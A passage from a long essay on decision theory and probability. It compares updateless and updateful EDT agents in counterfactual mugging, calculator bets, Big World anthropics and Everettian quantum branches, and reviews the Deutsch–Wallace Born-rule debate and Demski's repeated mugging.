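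A compromise suggested in reply to the button case is for an agent to care somewhat less about worlds where it doesn't exist. If counterfactual mugging offers $101 on heads in return for $100 on tails, a fully updateless agent pays, but an agent that gives the heads world less than about 99% of the weight of the tails world refuses. With the original prize of $10,000, the second agent pays as long as this relative weight is above 1%.

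DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives such a world no weight. The advocate of updateless choice challenges this view with another version of the mugging, in which the toss took place a million years ago and Omega would have made the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so we seem to have always been able to rule out the green one. But if the sky had turned green, people like us under a blue sky would have been merely possible, and Omega could still have predicted what they would do and acted on the prediction. If merely possible people conclude that they must be real because they can see the sky, and therefore refuse to pay, real people lose the prize. Merely possible people reason as we do, so we can't use this argument without their using it too.

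Christiano doubts that "exist" has a clear meaning in such cases, and suggests excluding worlds where your present decision has no effects rather than worlds where you don't exist. This update never changes what an agent does, which the first commenter took as a reason to skip it. But it doesn't let someone who sees tails say that the coin didn't land heads.

Christiano was less sure whether a selfish agent should be updateless with transparent boxes. In response, the commenter distinguished whether an agent would help a recent copy that has had a single different experience from whether it would help a version of itself that seems not to exist, such as the one that would have seen an empty box.

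| | Helps a version that seems not to exist | Doesn't help it |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps a copy with a different experience** | Reasonable | May rest on a confusion about existence |
| **Doesn't help the copy** | May rest on a confusion about personal identity | Possibly sensible for a selfish agent |

EDT with the minimal update and impartial values belongs in the top right cell. This placement explains why such an agent leaves the small box when other agents have boxes too, but takes both boxes when it is alone. DiGiovanni would presumably deny that this is a confusion, because in his view the people in the first case are real and the alternative self in the second is not.

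### Evidence in a Big World

The minimal update causes a more familiar problem for anyone who wants to learn about the universe. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, defines a Big World as one so large and random that every possible human observation is highly likely to be made by someone. He thinks current cosmology gives us good reason to believe we live in one. Black holes emit particles at random, and these have a tiny chance of forming a human brain in any given state. With infinitely many black holes, this will happen somewhere.

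Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, and a rival puts it at 3.1. Our instruments read 2.7. If both theories describe a Big World, both make it practically certain that someone gets this reading, so the fact that someone gets it doesn't favour either theory. The same argument applies to any other scientific question. Assuming that our observations are accurate wouldn't help, because in some unusual region the radiation really will be at 2.7 kelvin even if the second theory is right.

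Bostrom considers this conclusion absurd and attributes it to treating the evidence as only the fact that someone got the reading, when we also know that we got it. He proposes self-sampling, which means reasoning as if we were randomly selected from all observers. A far larger share of observers measure 2.7 kelvin if the first theory is true, so our reading supports that theory.

He illustrates this with three people whom God creates after tossing a fair coin. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on tails the numbers are reversed. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. Self-sampling and self-indication both raise the probability of heads to 2/3, and they agree because there are three people in either case. The minimal update leaves it at 1/2.

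If everyone with a black beard can bet on heads, the policy of betting is worthwhile at odds of up to 2:1, because heads produces two winners and tails only one loser. An EDT agent that cares about total winnings accepts the same odds if it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. If it first raises that probability to 2/3, it accepts up to 4:1. The update that lets it learn from the mirror also makes it count the number of black-bearded people twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. Similarly, an impartial EDT agent with the minimal update could bet sensibly on the background radiation while having no opinion about its temperature.

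Cosmologists also have reason to want the opinion. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose a method for testing theories that predict many observers with the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. They call all such beliefs that an observer holds at a given instant the observer's "subjective state". A theory usually allows several possible universes, each with its own probability. To find what it predicts for you, they weight each universe's probability by the number of observers there who are in your subjective state. They reject the minimal update, which drops universes with no such observer and otherwise keeps the original probabilities.

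In their example, a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one person in your state, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two such people, one of whom is about to have one. Their rule doubles the second universe's weight relative to its probability, so your chance of a heart attack is 3/5. With the minimal update it would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. Azhar and colleagues argue that if the theory is correct, treating yourself as a random member of this group maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly.

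The rule looks like self-indication, but Azhar and colleagues deny that they are committed to that view. A common objection to self-indication describes a "presumptuous philosopher", who is almost certain of a theory just because it predicts a trillion times as many observers as its rival. Azhar and colleagues weight by numbers of observers only when deriving predictions from a single theory, and compare theories by how well they predict new data. The effect of the weighting therefore depends on whether the numbers of observers differ between theories or between chance outcomes within one theory. The weighting favours the larger universe by 1,000 to 1 if, under one theory, a fair coin determined whether the universe contains one person in your state or a thousand, but it favours neither universe if two equally plausible theories each predict one of these numbers.

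This method would make the agent in the calculator bet 99% sure of X on seeing "true", if X and its negation are the two theories. An impartial EDT agent would then accept odds of 9,801:1. The method is meant for predicting observations, which doesn't require adding up the winnings of copies.

### How much of the observation to include

Neal also asks whether someone has made the observation, but he argues that the observation should include everything you remember. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning. "Non-indexical" means that you ask only whether someone with these memories exists, without using the fact that you are that person.

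In Neal's experiment, researchers recruit between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times. You are recruited and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on someone having got this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as likely as one. Neal considers this wrong because you had to get some sequence, so getting this one should not be evidence about the number of subjects. But he thinks being recruited at all should favour a large number more strongly than this calculation does.

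If you instead condition on all your memories, you are asking whether any subject shares your taste in music and opinion of rice pudding and also got this sequence. The probability that a given subject fits this description is a tiny number ε. With n subjects, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is very close to nε. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as likely as one, as under self-indication. The minimal update and self-indication agree whenever a match is improbable in every world under consideration.

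Neal estimates how large a universe would have to be for this to stop working. If each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons stores one bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of human memories. He generously allows for 10^42 observers in the part of the universe we can observe. The whole universe would still have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times larger than this part before another person was likely to share all your memories. In a smaller universe, someone with your memories is much more likely to have seen 2.7 kelvin if that is the right temperature than if it is not, so astronomers can learn from the measurement without self-sampling.

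Neal's method also favours universes with more observers, but extra observers make no difference once a match is nearly certain. He doesn't dismiss infinite universes, but he thinks that taking them seriously would cause problems beyond our theory of evidence. He asks why we should strive for a good outcome here if everything is bound to happen somewhere. Azhar and colleagues also confine themselves to finite universes, because comparing infinite numbers of observers requires a further rule that physicists haven't agreed on. The calculation for N observers is also limited to finite universes, because an agent can't use total winnings to choose between actions if the total is infinite whatever it does.

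Full conditioning protects ordinary science, but it creates a problem for an agent that follows EDT, because people with different memories can still choose alike. Suppose 1,000 people use calculators and would all respond to "true" in the same way, though no two have the same memories. If you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories saw "true", the odds of X rise to 99:1. You should then expect about 990 people, including yourself, to bet if X is true and about 11 if it is false. You would therefore accept odds of up to 8,918:1, the same as an EDT agent using self-indication.

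The universe in this example is small with respect to your full set of memories, and large with respect to "someone sees 'true' on a calculator". EDT with the minimal update is updateless by default only if the agent conditions on a description that fits everyone whose choice is linked to its own on this occasion. Beauty loses in Conitzer's coloured rooms for the same reason, because she conditions on the colour she sees but expects to make the same choice in either colour. She could avoid the loss by conditioning only on waking in a room that is either white or black, but she would have to ignore which colour she sees. An updateless agent leaves its whole observation out of its beliefs, so it doesn't have to decide how much to include.

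### Savage's small worlds

Savage's distinction between small worlds and the grand world is also about the level of detail in a description, but it is unrelated to the number of observers. A small world in his sense is a simplified model that someone uses for a particular decision, and the grand world is the full description that it simplifies.

In *Ambiguity Aversion, Modern Bayesianism and Small Worlds*, Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues develop the idea in terms of the language an agent uses for its beliefs. Their "world" consists of the hypotheses the agent considers, the statements that might be evidence for them, and the logical relations between the two. It is small if there are few hypotheses and the list doesn't change. In a small world, they recommend that the agent work out the prior it would have had before any specific evidence, and condition that prior on everything it has learnt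 since. They don't expect this to work in a large world, where the agent may later think of a hypothesis that the prior didn't cover. Adding it would change the probabilities of all the others.

The same case can be small under one distinction and large under the other. A draw from an urn of ten balls is a small world for Savage, even if the universe contains infinitely many people making the same draw. A lone inventor who can't list the possible results of her work faces a large world in the sense of Koundouri and colleagues, although nobody else makes her observations. An updateless agent has particular reason to worry about possibilities it can't list, because it has to choose its policy from a prior that already covers everything it might need to consider.

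## Quantum outcomes and other physical chance

Christiano's bet requires a universe with many copies of the agent, and he thinks the best reason to expect such a universe is an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. If that interpretation is right, a person who is alone on her planet still has copies who see different results. So how she should bet after seeing a result could depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

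### One outcome or all of them

Quantum mechanics describes a particle before a measurement as a combination of possible results, such as "up" and "down". Each result has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the result's Born weight. The weights add up to 1. In experiments, a result with a Born weight of 0.9 occurs in about 90% of repeated measurements. Physicists call this regularity the Born rule.

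According to collapse theories, a measurement has one result, the Born weight is the chance of getting it, and the other possibilities disappear. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that they remain. In his view, the combination spreads from the particle to the measuring device and then to the person who reads it, so that one branch of the universe contains a person who sees "up" and another a person who sees "down". Interaction with the surroundings keeps the branches from noticeably affecting each other, a process called decoherence.

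On this picture, every result with a positive weight occurs, so it is unclear what the weights could be probabilities of. Baxter (2026) answers with a card game in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* If a dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players, someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 chance of getting it. Likewise, it can be certain that someone will see "up" but uncertain what a given observer will see.

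The minimal update uses only facts of the first kind. In Everett's universe, someone sees "up" and someone sees "down", so seeing "up" rules out nothing. If instead a measurement has only one result and only one person reads it, seeing "up" rules out every world where the result was "down".

### A bet on two devices

The following example does not come from the literature. A device measures a particle and displays "up" or "down". Type A devices give "up" a Born weight of 0.9, and type B devices give it 0.1. You have one device, which you consider equally likely to be either type, and it displays "up". You can then bet that the device is type A, winning $1 if it is and losing $L if it is type B. You follow EDT and care about your copies' winnings as much as your own.

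If only one outcome occurs, conditioning on "up" raises the probability of type A to 90%. The bet is worth 0.9 − 0.1L dollars, so you accept odds of up to 9:1.

If all outcomes occur, the "up" branches have a total weight of 0.9 for a type A device and 0.1 for type B. Your copies in those branches bet if you do. Suppose you again raise the probability of type A to 90%, and then add up the winnings across branches, multiplying each by the branch's weight. The bet is now worth

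0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.81 − 0.01L,

and you accept odds of up to 81:1. This is the double counting of the calculator bet, with branch weights instead of numbers of copies.

An updateless agent values the bet at 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 × L, or 0.45 − 0.05L, whether one outcome occurs or all of them do. If only one occurs, 0.45 is the probability that the device is type A and displays "up". If all of them occur, 0.45 is the probability of type A multiplied by the weight of the "up" branches. The limit is 9:1 in both cases, and EDT with the minimal update gives the same limit.

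An updateful EDT agent that uses Born weights as probabilities therefore has to judge how likely each picture of quantum mechanics is before it can decide whether to bet. If it considers the two pictures equally likely, it values the bet at the average of 0.9 − 0.1L and 0.81 − 0.01L, and accepts odds of up to about 15.5:1. The updateless agent accepts odds of up to 9:1 regardless of how likely it considers the Everett interpretation.

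These results assume that the agent cares about what happens in a branch in proportion to the branch's Born weight. Suppose instead that it cares equally about one "up" branch and one "down" branch, whatever their weights. The longest odds it accepts are then:

| | One outcome occurs | All occur, concern follows weight | All occur, equal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, raises type A to 90% | 9:1 | 81:1 | 9:1 |
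| Updateless | 9:1 | 9:1 | 1:1 |

An updateless agent that cares equally about every branch ignores the display, because each type of device has one "up" branch. The agent uses the Born weights only through the assumption about how much it cares about each branch, so it relies on that assumption more than an agent that has already used the weights to revise its beliefs.

The same issue arises if the researchers in the Sleeping Beauty problem toss a quantum coin, for example by sending a photon towards a half-silvered mirror. In Everett's picture, Beauty already knows that the coin lands both ways, and is uncertain only about which branch she is in. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* points out that this avoids one complaint against thirders, that Beauty has to change her mind about the world without new evidence about it. But a quantum coin is also the best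 fair coin available, so the paper maintains that she should have the same credences as she would with an ordinary one. By that standard, an agent is making a mistake if it bets at 9:1 under one picture and 81:1 under the other.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

David Deutsch argued in 1999 that if Everett is right, a rational agent must weight branches by their Born weights. Wallace (2009) turned this into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. His agent knows that all outcomes occur and knows their weights. She chooses between acts, which are physical processes that prepare a particle, measure it and give a reward in each branch.

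Four premises say which acts are available:

- Reward availability: for any reward, she can choose an act that gives it to all her future selves.
- Branching availability: she can split into any number of branches, with any positive weights that add up to 1.
- Erasure: if two situations have the same reward, she can turn them into the same physical state by destroying all traces of how she got there.
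- Problem continuity: if an act is available, so are all sufficiently similar ones.

Six more restrict her preferences:

- Ordering: her preferences rank the acts consistently, so if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- Diachronic consistency: if her future self in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, she prefers it now.
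- Microstate indifference: she doesn't care about microscopic differences within the same large-scale state.
- Branching indifference: she doesn't care whether she branches, as long as this leaves her future selves' rewards unchanged.
- State supervenience: her preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- Solution continuity: if she prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to them don't alter this.

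Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weights, and she can choose to receive a reward on "up" or on "down". After either act, her future selves can erase the result and keep only the reward or the lack of one. They are indifferent to the erasure because it leaves their rewards unchanged. By diachronic consistency, she is indifferent between each act and the same act followed by erasure. With erasure, both acts produce the same state, with a reward at weight 1/2 and no reward at weight 1/2. By state supervenience and ordering, she must be indifferent between the original acts.

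Unequal weights require one more step. Suppose an act gives a reward in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. Her future self in the first branch can split it into two branches of weight 1/3 each, and is indifferent to doing so. Two of the three equal branches then have the reward, just as if she had measured something with three equally weighted results and been rewarded on two of them. So she ranks acts by the total weight of the branches with the reward, regardless of how many branches there are.

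To extend this to other rewards, Wallace assigns a good reward a utility of 1 and a bad one a utility of 0. A reward between them has utility w if the agent is indifferent between getting it in every branch and getting the good reward in branches with total weight w and the bad one in the rest. Applying diachronic consistency repeatedly then shows that the agent prefers the act with the highest Born-weighted average utility.

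Ordinary decision theory requires an agent to bet according to some set of probabilities, but its axioms allow someone to be 99% sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads. Philosophers usually add a separate postulate that beliefs should match known chances. Wallace claims to prove the corresponding principle for Everettian branches, and he thinks other accounts of chance lack such a proof.

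Much of the proof depends on branching indifference. Wallace defends it by arguing that nobody could act on the opposite preference. Branching happens constantly, and the number of branches depends on how finely one chooses to divide the quantum state. An agent that wanted more branches, or wanted to treat each one equally, would have no definite number to work with.

Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, replies that the absence of a branch count doesn't establish the Born rule. There might be no correct weighting, or a different one might be correct. He cites an example by the philosopher David Albert in which a branch's importance is its Born weight multiplied by the observer's body mass. Mallah thinks the argument for the Born rule depends mainly on the claim that branches with equal Born weights deserve equal treatment, which he considers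 equivalent to the rule itself. He thinks erasing the result doesn't establish this claim, because whatever determines a branch's importance might differ between the two acts before the erasure.

The argument may also be circular. Wallace defines the branches using decoherence, which makes interference between them very small as measured by the Born weights. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) reports the objection that this use of decoherence may already rely on the Born rule. If so, the proof would show at most that someone who disregards branches of tiny weight should also follow the Born rule elsewhere.

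### Weights as degrees of concern

Some Everettians say that a person about to make a measurement should be uncertain which result she will see. Greaves (2003) rejects this in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. If the person knows the quantum state and accepts the Everett interpretation, she knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down", and there is no further fact about which of them will be her. She still has to decide what to do for them, and Greaves interprets the branch weights as how much a rational agent cares about each of her future branches.

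Wei Dai proposed a similar interpretation of the weights an updateless agent gives to programs. His agent may care about programs that describe worlds nobody has shown to exist, whereas in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics all the branches exist and their weights come from physics.

Greaves acknowledges that giving up uncertainty weakens Deutsch's argument. The version she discusses assumes that an agent doesn't care how a quantity is measured, as long as the particle's state, the quantity and the rewards are the same. This assumption seems reasonable if the agent only wants to know her chance of a reward. It is less obviously reasonable if two measuring methods produce different sets of successors and she cares about the successors themselves. Greaves therefore accepts as a basic principle that a rational Everettian cares about her successors in proportion to their Born weights.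 In her view, the theorem illustrates that this principle is coherent, but can't persuade someone who rejects it.

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) objects that the axioms presuppose what they should explain. Under one axiom in an earlier version of Wallace's proof, adding further possible outcomes to an event makes it more likely. But if every outcome occurs, one could also call every event that contains a possible outcome maximally likely. Price thinks Everettians need to establish that something plays the role of uncertainty before they can prove which numbers measure it.

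Price doesn't think survival can fill the gap. We can bet on whether a child will be happy after our death, so ordinary decision theory doesn't require an agent to expect to experience the outcomes it cares about. A theory based on uncertainty about which branch one will find oneself in covers fewer decisions. Greaves's account avoids this problem, but Price also objects that if all the outcomes are real, an agent can have preferences about how they are distributed among her successors, and rationality doesn't require those preferences to take the form of a weighted average.

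For instance, someone might accept a 1% risk of ruin for herself but refuse to create a branch of weight 0.01 in which a real successor is ruined. Armstrong's Beauty is similarly free to care about her copies' total or average welfare. Someone who judges every act by its worst branch violates solution continuity, because a new branch of arbitrarily small weight could reverse her preference. Whether this makes her irrational depends on why we should accept the axiom.

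In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) denies that Wallace's axioms define rationality and argues that coherent strategies can violate some of them. He also considers it incoherent to build a mathematically exact decision theory on branches that decoherence defines only approximately. Using toy models with many worlds, he argues that branch weights could exist without any role in rational choice or in testing theories. He considers those two roles logically separate, so a proof that agents should bet by the weights would not by itself show that experiments can confirm them.

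This criticism doesn't affect the comparison between agents. If concern doesn't follow the Born weights, an updateless Everettian has no reason to bet at 9:1 on the two devices. But an agent that assumes that concern does follow them, and has also used them to revise its beliefs, still bets at 81:1.

### Testing a theory in which everything happens

The evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of frequencies, and in Everett's theory every sequence of results occurs in some branch. If you toss a fair quantum coin ten times, a theory in which only one outcome occurs gives the sequence you see a probability of 1/1,024, while Everett's theory makes it certain that someone sees that sequence. The minimal update therefore multiplies the odds of Everett's theory by 1,024, whatever the sequence was.

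*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that an observation shouldn't count as strong support for Everett merely because a low-weight branch contains it. Counting it that way inflates belief in Everett, which would mislead a physicist who wants to know which theory is true. The inflated belief doesn't worsen the bets of an EDT agent that cares about branches in proportion to their weight, because what happens in a branch of weight 1/1,024 matters 1,024 times less to it.

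Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, set out to explain how statistics can support a branching theory without assuming that any such theory is correct. They conclude that evidence can confirm a branching theory in the same way it confirms a theory of chance. Greaves, in *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem*, says the method borrows from the decision theory of Savage and de Finetti, which doesn't depend on any physical theory.

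The two devices illustrate how such an account could work. Before the measurement, the agent assigns 0.45 to type A with "up" and 0.05 to type B with "up". Each number can combine a belief about the device with a degree of concern for a branch. Savage's conditional preferences use only the terms for "up", whose ratio is 9:1. An agent that adopts this ratio after seeing "up" has learnt from the result in the ordinary sense. It double-counts only if it multiplies by the branch weights again.

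Dawid and Thebault (2014) argue that the Deutsch–Wallace approach is not empirically viable. On their reading, Greaves and Myrvold avoid the problem by assigning Born weights to branches as a primitive, non-probabilistic quantity. The weights in the test then come from an extra assumption rather than from a proof about what rational agents must do. Schwarz thinks that neither a basic norm of rationality nor the decision-theoretic proofs can explain why credences should follow branch weights. He suggests treating the weights like chances on the Humean view that chances summarise patterns in what happens.

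Kent offers an account of randomness in a single world that he says Everettians can't copy. One can replace a theory of chance with a deterministic theory that requires a long binary string as input. The theory doesn't predict the string, and observers discover it piece by piece. Scientists then prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, taking the string's length into account. This lets them test theories without treating probability as fundamental.

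Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, considers recent Everettian accounts vulnerable because they depend on probability theory itself. He thinks Everettians still have to explain what probability means when every possible outcome happens and why it should follow the Born rule. His solution uses beliefs about one's location in worlds that extend through time, together with a version of quantum mechanics that treats past and future alike.

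*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives Born weights from conditions on how the weights of stable records behave when the records are divided more finely. It uses no premises about rational choice, so it avoids the objections to Wallace's account of rationality. But a theorem about which weights are possible doesn't establish how much an agent should care about a branch.

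Baxter postulates that the Born weights are objective probabilities for the records that an observer's successors will have. He points out that collapse theories also add the Born rule as a postulate, and argues that having only one real outcome wouldn't explain its probability. His account lets Everettians make the same predictions as collapse theorists and draw the same inferences from recorded results. An agent that accepts this account can raise the probability of type A to 90% after seeing "up". But if the agent also values its copies' winnings by branch weight, it accepts the 81:1 bet. A successful account of quantum probability therefore wouldn't settle how to combine updating with EDT.

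### Counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin

If Omega's coin is a quantum one and all outcomes occur, then when you see tails, a copy of you in another branch has seen heads. That copy receives $10,000 if Omega predicted that you would pay, so paying benefits a real person instead of someone who might have existed. *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an updateless agent's decision as influencing both the "heads branch" and the "tails branch" of the universe, and with a quantum coin this description can be literally true.

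An EDT agent that cares about its copies now pays even after conditioning. When it sees tails, it learns which branch it is in, but the heads branch still exists. With each branch weighted 1/2, paying is again worth $4,950.

The agent doesn't need to be confident in Everett. Let q be its prior probability for his picture. Under the minimal update, seeing tails leaves the Everettian world with its full weight of q and the world where only tails occurs with (1 − q)/2. Paying is then worth

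4,950q − 100 × (1 − q)/2 = 5,000q − 50

before rescaling, which is positive if q is above 1%.

On Everett's picture, both outcomes occur, which answers the complaint that paying sacrifices real money for a world that doesn't exist. DiGiovanni gives the heads world no weight because it doesn't exist, so on this picture he would need another reason to ignore the heads branch. Demski's proposal allows someone to refuse because she cares only about how the coin really landed, but if both outcomes occur, there is no single way it really landed.

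An agent can still refuse to pay Omega after a quantum coin lands tails if she cares only about the people in her own branch. A selfish agent that has seen tails would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) also refuses, however much she cares about people in the other branch, because Omega has already made its prediction and paying now has no effect there. A quantum coin also doesn't help an updateless agent decide how much prior weight to give No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega.

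Nesov's original version avoids quantum copies by stipulating that the coin lands tails in almost all branches. If heads has branch weight h, an agent that cares about its real copies in proportion to their weight gains from paying only if 10,000h > 100(1 − h), which means h must be above about 1%. Below that, an updateful EDT agent that knows h refuses to pay. An updateless agent still pays if it initially thought the coin was as likely to land heads in almost all branches as tails in almost all branches.

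### Errors that split the copies and errors they share

Copies can also see different things without quantum branching, as in Christiano's calculator bet, where each calculator errs independently. Suppose instead that the only possible source of error is a shared design fault, which has a 1% chance of being present and would make all the calculators wrong about X. Then either all N copies see "true" or none of them do.

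After conditioning on "true", an EDT agent is 99% sure of X and expects N copies to bet in either case, whether X is true or false. The bet is worth 0.99N − 0.01N × L, so the agent accepts odds of up to 99:1. The updateless agent compares 0.495N with 0.005N × L and accepts the same odds. There is no double counting, because the number of people who bet is no longer evidence about X.

Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent ones. The figures below assume that a shared fault reverses the answers on all the calculators, and that independent errors can then reverse individual answers again. They apply to an updateful EDT agent that uses the self-sampling or self-indication update.

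| Independent error rate | Chance of a shared fault | Longest odds, updateful EDT | Longest odds, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9,801:1 | 99:1 |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | about 5,000:1 | about 99:1 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 198:1 | 99.5:1 |
| 0 | 1% | 99:1 | 99:1 |

A one-in-10,000 chance of a shared fault halves the longest odds that the updateful agent accepts. If a fault makes nearly all the calculators wrong, nearly all the copies who bet lose together. The agent adds up their losses, so this rare case matters about as much as the far more common one in which only a few copies lose. Christiano's result therefore requires great confidence that the errors are independent.

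Having many copies doesn't guarantee a large world in the sense defined earlier. If N people have calculators that share a fault, they all see the same display, so there is some relevant observation that nobody makes. The minimal update then raises X to 99%, as it would for a single person.

### Whether everyday chance is quantum

On Everett's picture, if a quantum event causes a shared fault, the copies on one planet agree with each other but disagree with their counterparts in other branches. Suppose an engineer's slip causes the fault and occurs in branches with a total weight of 0.01. If X is true, branches of weight 0.99 display "true", and if X is false, branches of weight 0.01 do. An EDT agent that conditions and then adds up winnings by branch weight again accepts odds of 9,801:1. If only one outcome occurs, it accepts 99:1.

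Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability for physical randomness goes back to quantum uncertainty, which ordinary processes amplify until it affects large objects.

Their basic model is a set of colliding balls. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is a small uncertainty Δb in how squarely two balls collide. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where r is a ball's radius and l is the average distance between collisions. After n collisions it is

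Δb × (1 + 2l/r)^n.

Once this reaches r, the quantum state no longer determines which ball takes part in the next collision. Billiard balls reach that point after about 8 collisions, and bumper cars after about 25. For molecules in water or air, the formula gives less than one collision, so quantum uncertainty dominates from the start. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in these fluids is quantum.

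Albrecht and Phillips then estimate the effect on a coin toss. The nerve signals that trigger the toss vary in timing by about a millisecond. Other researchers have attributed this variation to the random opening and closing of channels in nerve cells. These channels respond to the motion of molecules in the surrounding water. Albrecht and Phillips assume a coin one centimetre across, a hand moving at 5 metres per second and a flick that adds another 5. Allowing for errors in both the throw and the catch, they find an uncertainty of about half a rotation. That is enough to make the result depend entirely on the timing of the nerve signals, and therefore on quantum events.

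They present this as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably neglected important factors. The estimate also doesn't show that every coin toss has branch weights of exactly 1/2, since a skilled thrower might reduce the uncertainty. But if they are roughly right, someone who accepts the Everett interpretation can't treat counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin differently from the quantum version, because the copy who saw heads would be equally real in both.

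Albrecht and Phillips limit their claim to the probabilities of observations given a theory, and exclude the prior probabilities of theories, which they regard as personal choices. An updateless agent's bet on the devices uses both kinds of probability, because the weight of "up" comes from physics, while the even odds between type A and type B may describe only the agent's ignorance.

Albrecht and Phillips are also sceptical about assigning probabilities to which of several identical copies you are. Suppose two systems, A and B, are in a known quantum state and you are going to measure one of them, but nothing determines which. The quantum state gives the probability of each result for A and for B, but not for "whichever system I measure". To calculate that, you also need the probability that you measure A and the probability that you measure B. Cosmologists face the same problem if, in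 their theory, the universe contains distant copies of them with identical evidence. Albrecht and Phillips object to filling the gap with classical probabilities that don't come from a quantum process. On their view, the Born weights of branches wouldn't justify the self-sampling update for copies elsewhere in the same universe.

The digits of pi seem to be a counterexample to Albrecht and Phillips's main claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit, which looks random to anyone who hasn't calculated it, although no quantum event affects its value. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from the choice of position, so the fairness of such bets depends on how people make that choice. Someone who knew enough of pi could always choose positions containing a 1. But if a person picks positions without knowing their digits, or uses a roulette wheel to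 pick them, they argue that quantum noise ensures the choice is unrelated to the digits.

For an agent with copies in different branches, it matters whether the uncertainty is about a physical event or a digit of pi. If Omega spins a roulette wheel to choose a position in pi and asks for money when the digit there is odd, the digit will be odd in some branches and even in others, so some real copies can receive the prize. If Omega always uses the millionth digit, every copy gets the same result.

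## Learning without updating: proofs, surprises and repeated bets, 2018 to 2026

An agent that never revises its prior can still benefit from experience, because its policy can make its actions depend on what it observes. Suppose two agents with even priors watch draws from the urn that is either 90% red or 90% blue, with each ball returned before the next draw. After k more red balls than blue, the agent that conditions puts the odds of "mostly red" at 9^k to 1. The other follows the best ex ante policy and accepts bets on "mostly red" up to the same odds. With a lead of three red balls, both accept odds of up to 729 to 1, so their bets don't show which one still has an even prior.

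In a reply to Martín Soto's 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. He adds that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything.

In the urn problem, the agent's actions after drawing red balls don't affect the worlds where it draws blue ones. It is less clear that an updateless agent learns properly when its actions after one observation do affect worlds where it observes something else.

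### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), describes a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin once, it lands tails, and you pay $100 as in the ordinary version. Omega then returns every week forever with the same offer, based on the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the tails case and brought you $10,000 for each week in which the simulated you paid.

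Paying for n weeks has an ex ante value of 4,950n dollars, so if one payment is worth making, they all are. An updateless agent keeps paying even after losing $10,000 over a hundred weeks and receiving nothing. Demski assumes that utility is linear in money and that later payments count for less, which keeps the totals finite. Discounting shrinks each week's gains and losses by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice.

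If Omega tossed a new coin each week, someone who always paid would be about $495,000 ahead after a hundred weeks in nearly every world, and she could see from her bank balance that the policy worked. If a single toss decided every week's outcome, the hundred payments would amount to one bet with a hundred times the stakes, and in half the worlds she would pay every week and receive nothing.

Demski expects many readers to feel foolish at some point for giving up money to benefit a heads world that never existed. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a digit of pi, which is also the same every week. One commenter on the essay, however, finds the updateless agent's behaviour in the repeated mugging acceptable, and thinks the real difficulty is the philosophical problem of working out what our priors should be.

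### Learning which problem one faces

Demski's second argument doesn't depend on how seriously one takes Omega. Anyone who says that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the decision. But a real agent has to find out what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior, which will include some very odd worlds.

In one of them, Lizard World, lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega. Suppose the prior gives Earth and Lizard World 50% each, and Omega makes its offer once on Earth. Paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950, and refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses Omega on Earth, even after decades of seeing no lizards. Even if the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward of about $5 billion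 is enough to make the agent refuse.

As with No-mega, evidence doesn't correct the agent's mistake, if it is a mistake. The agent still cares what the lizards would think after it sees evidence that it is on Earth, although it can use that evidence for other things, such as catching the right bus.

Demski states two conditions that would rule this out. Let P₀ be the prior and P_n the prior conditioned on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

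- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to P_n.
- Eventual Learning: at time t, the agent chooses the best policy according to P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit as t does.

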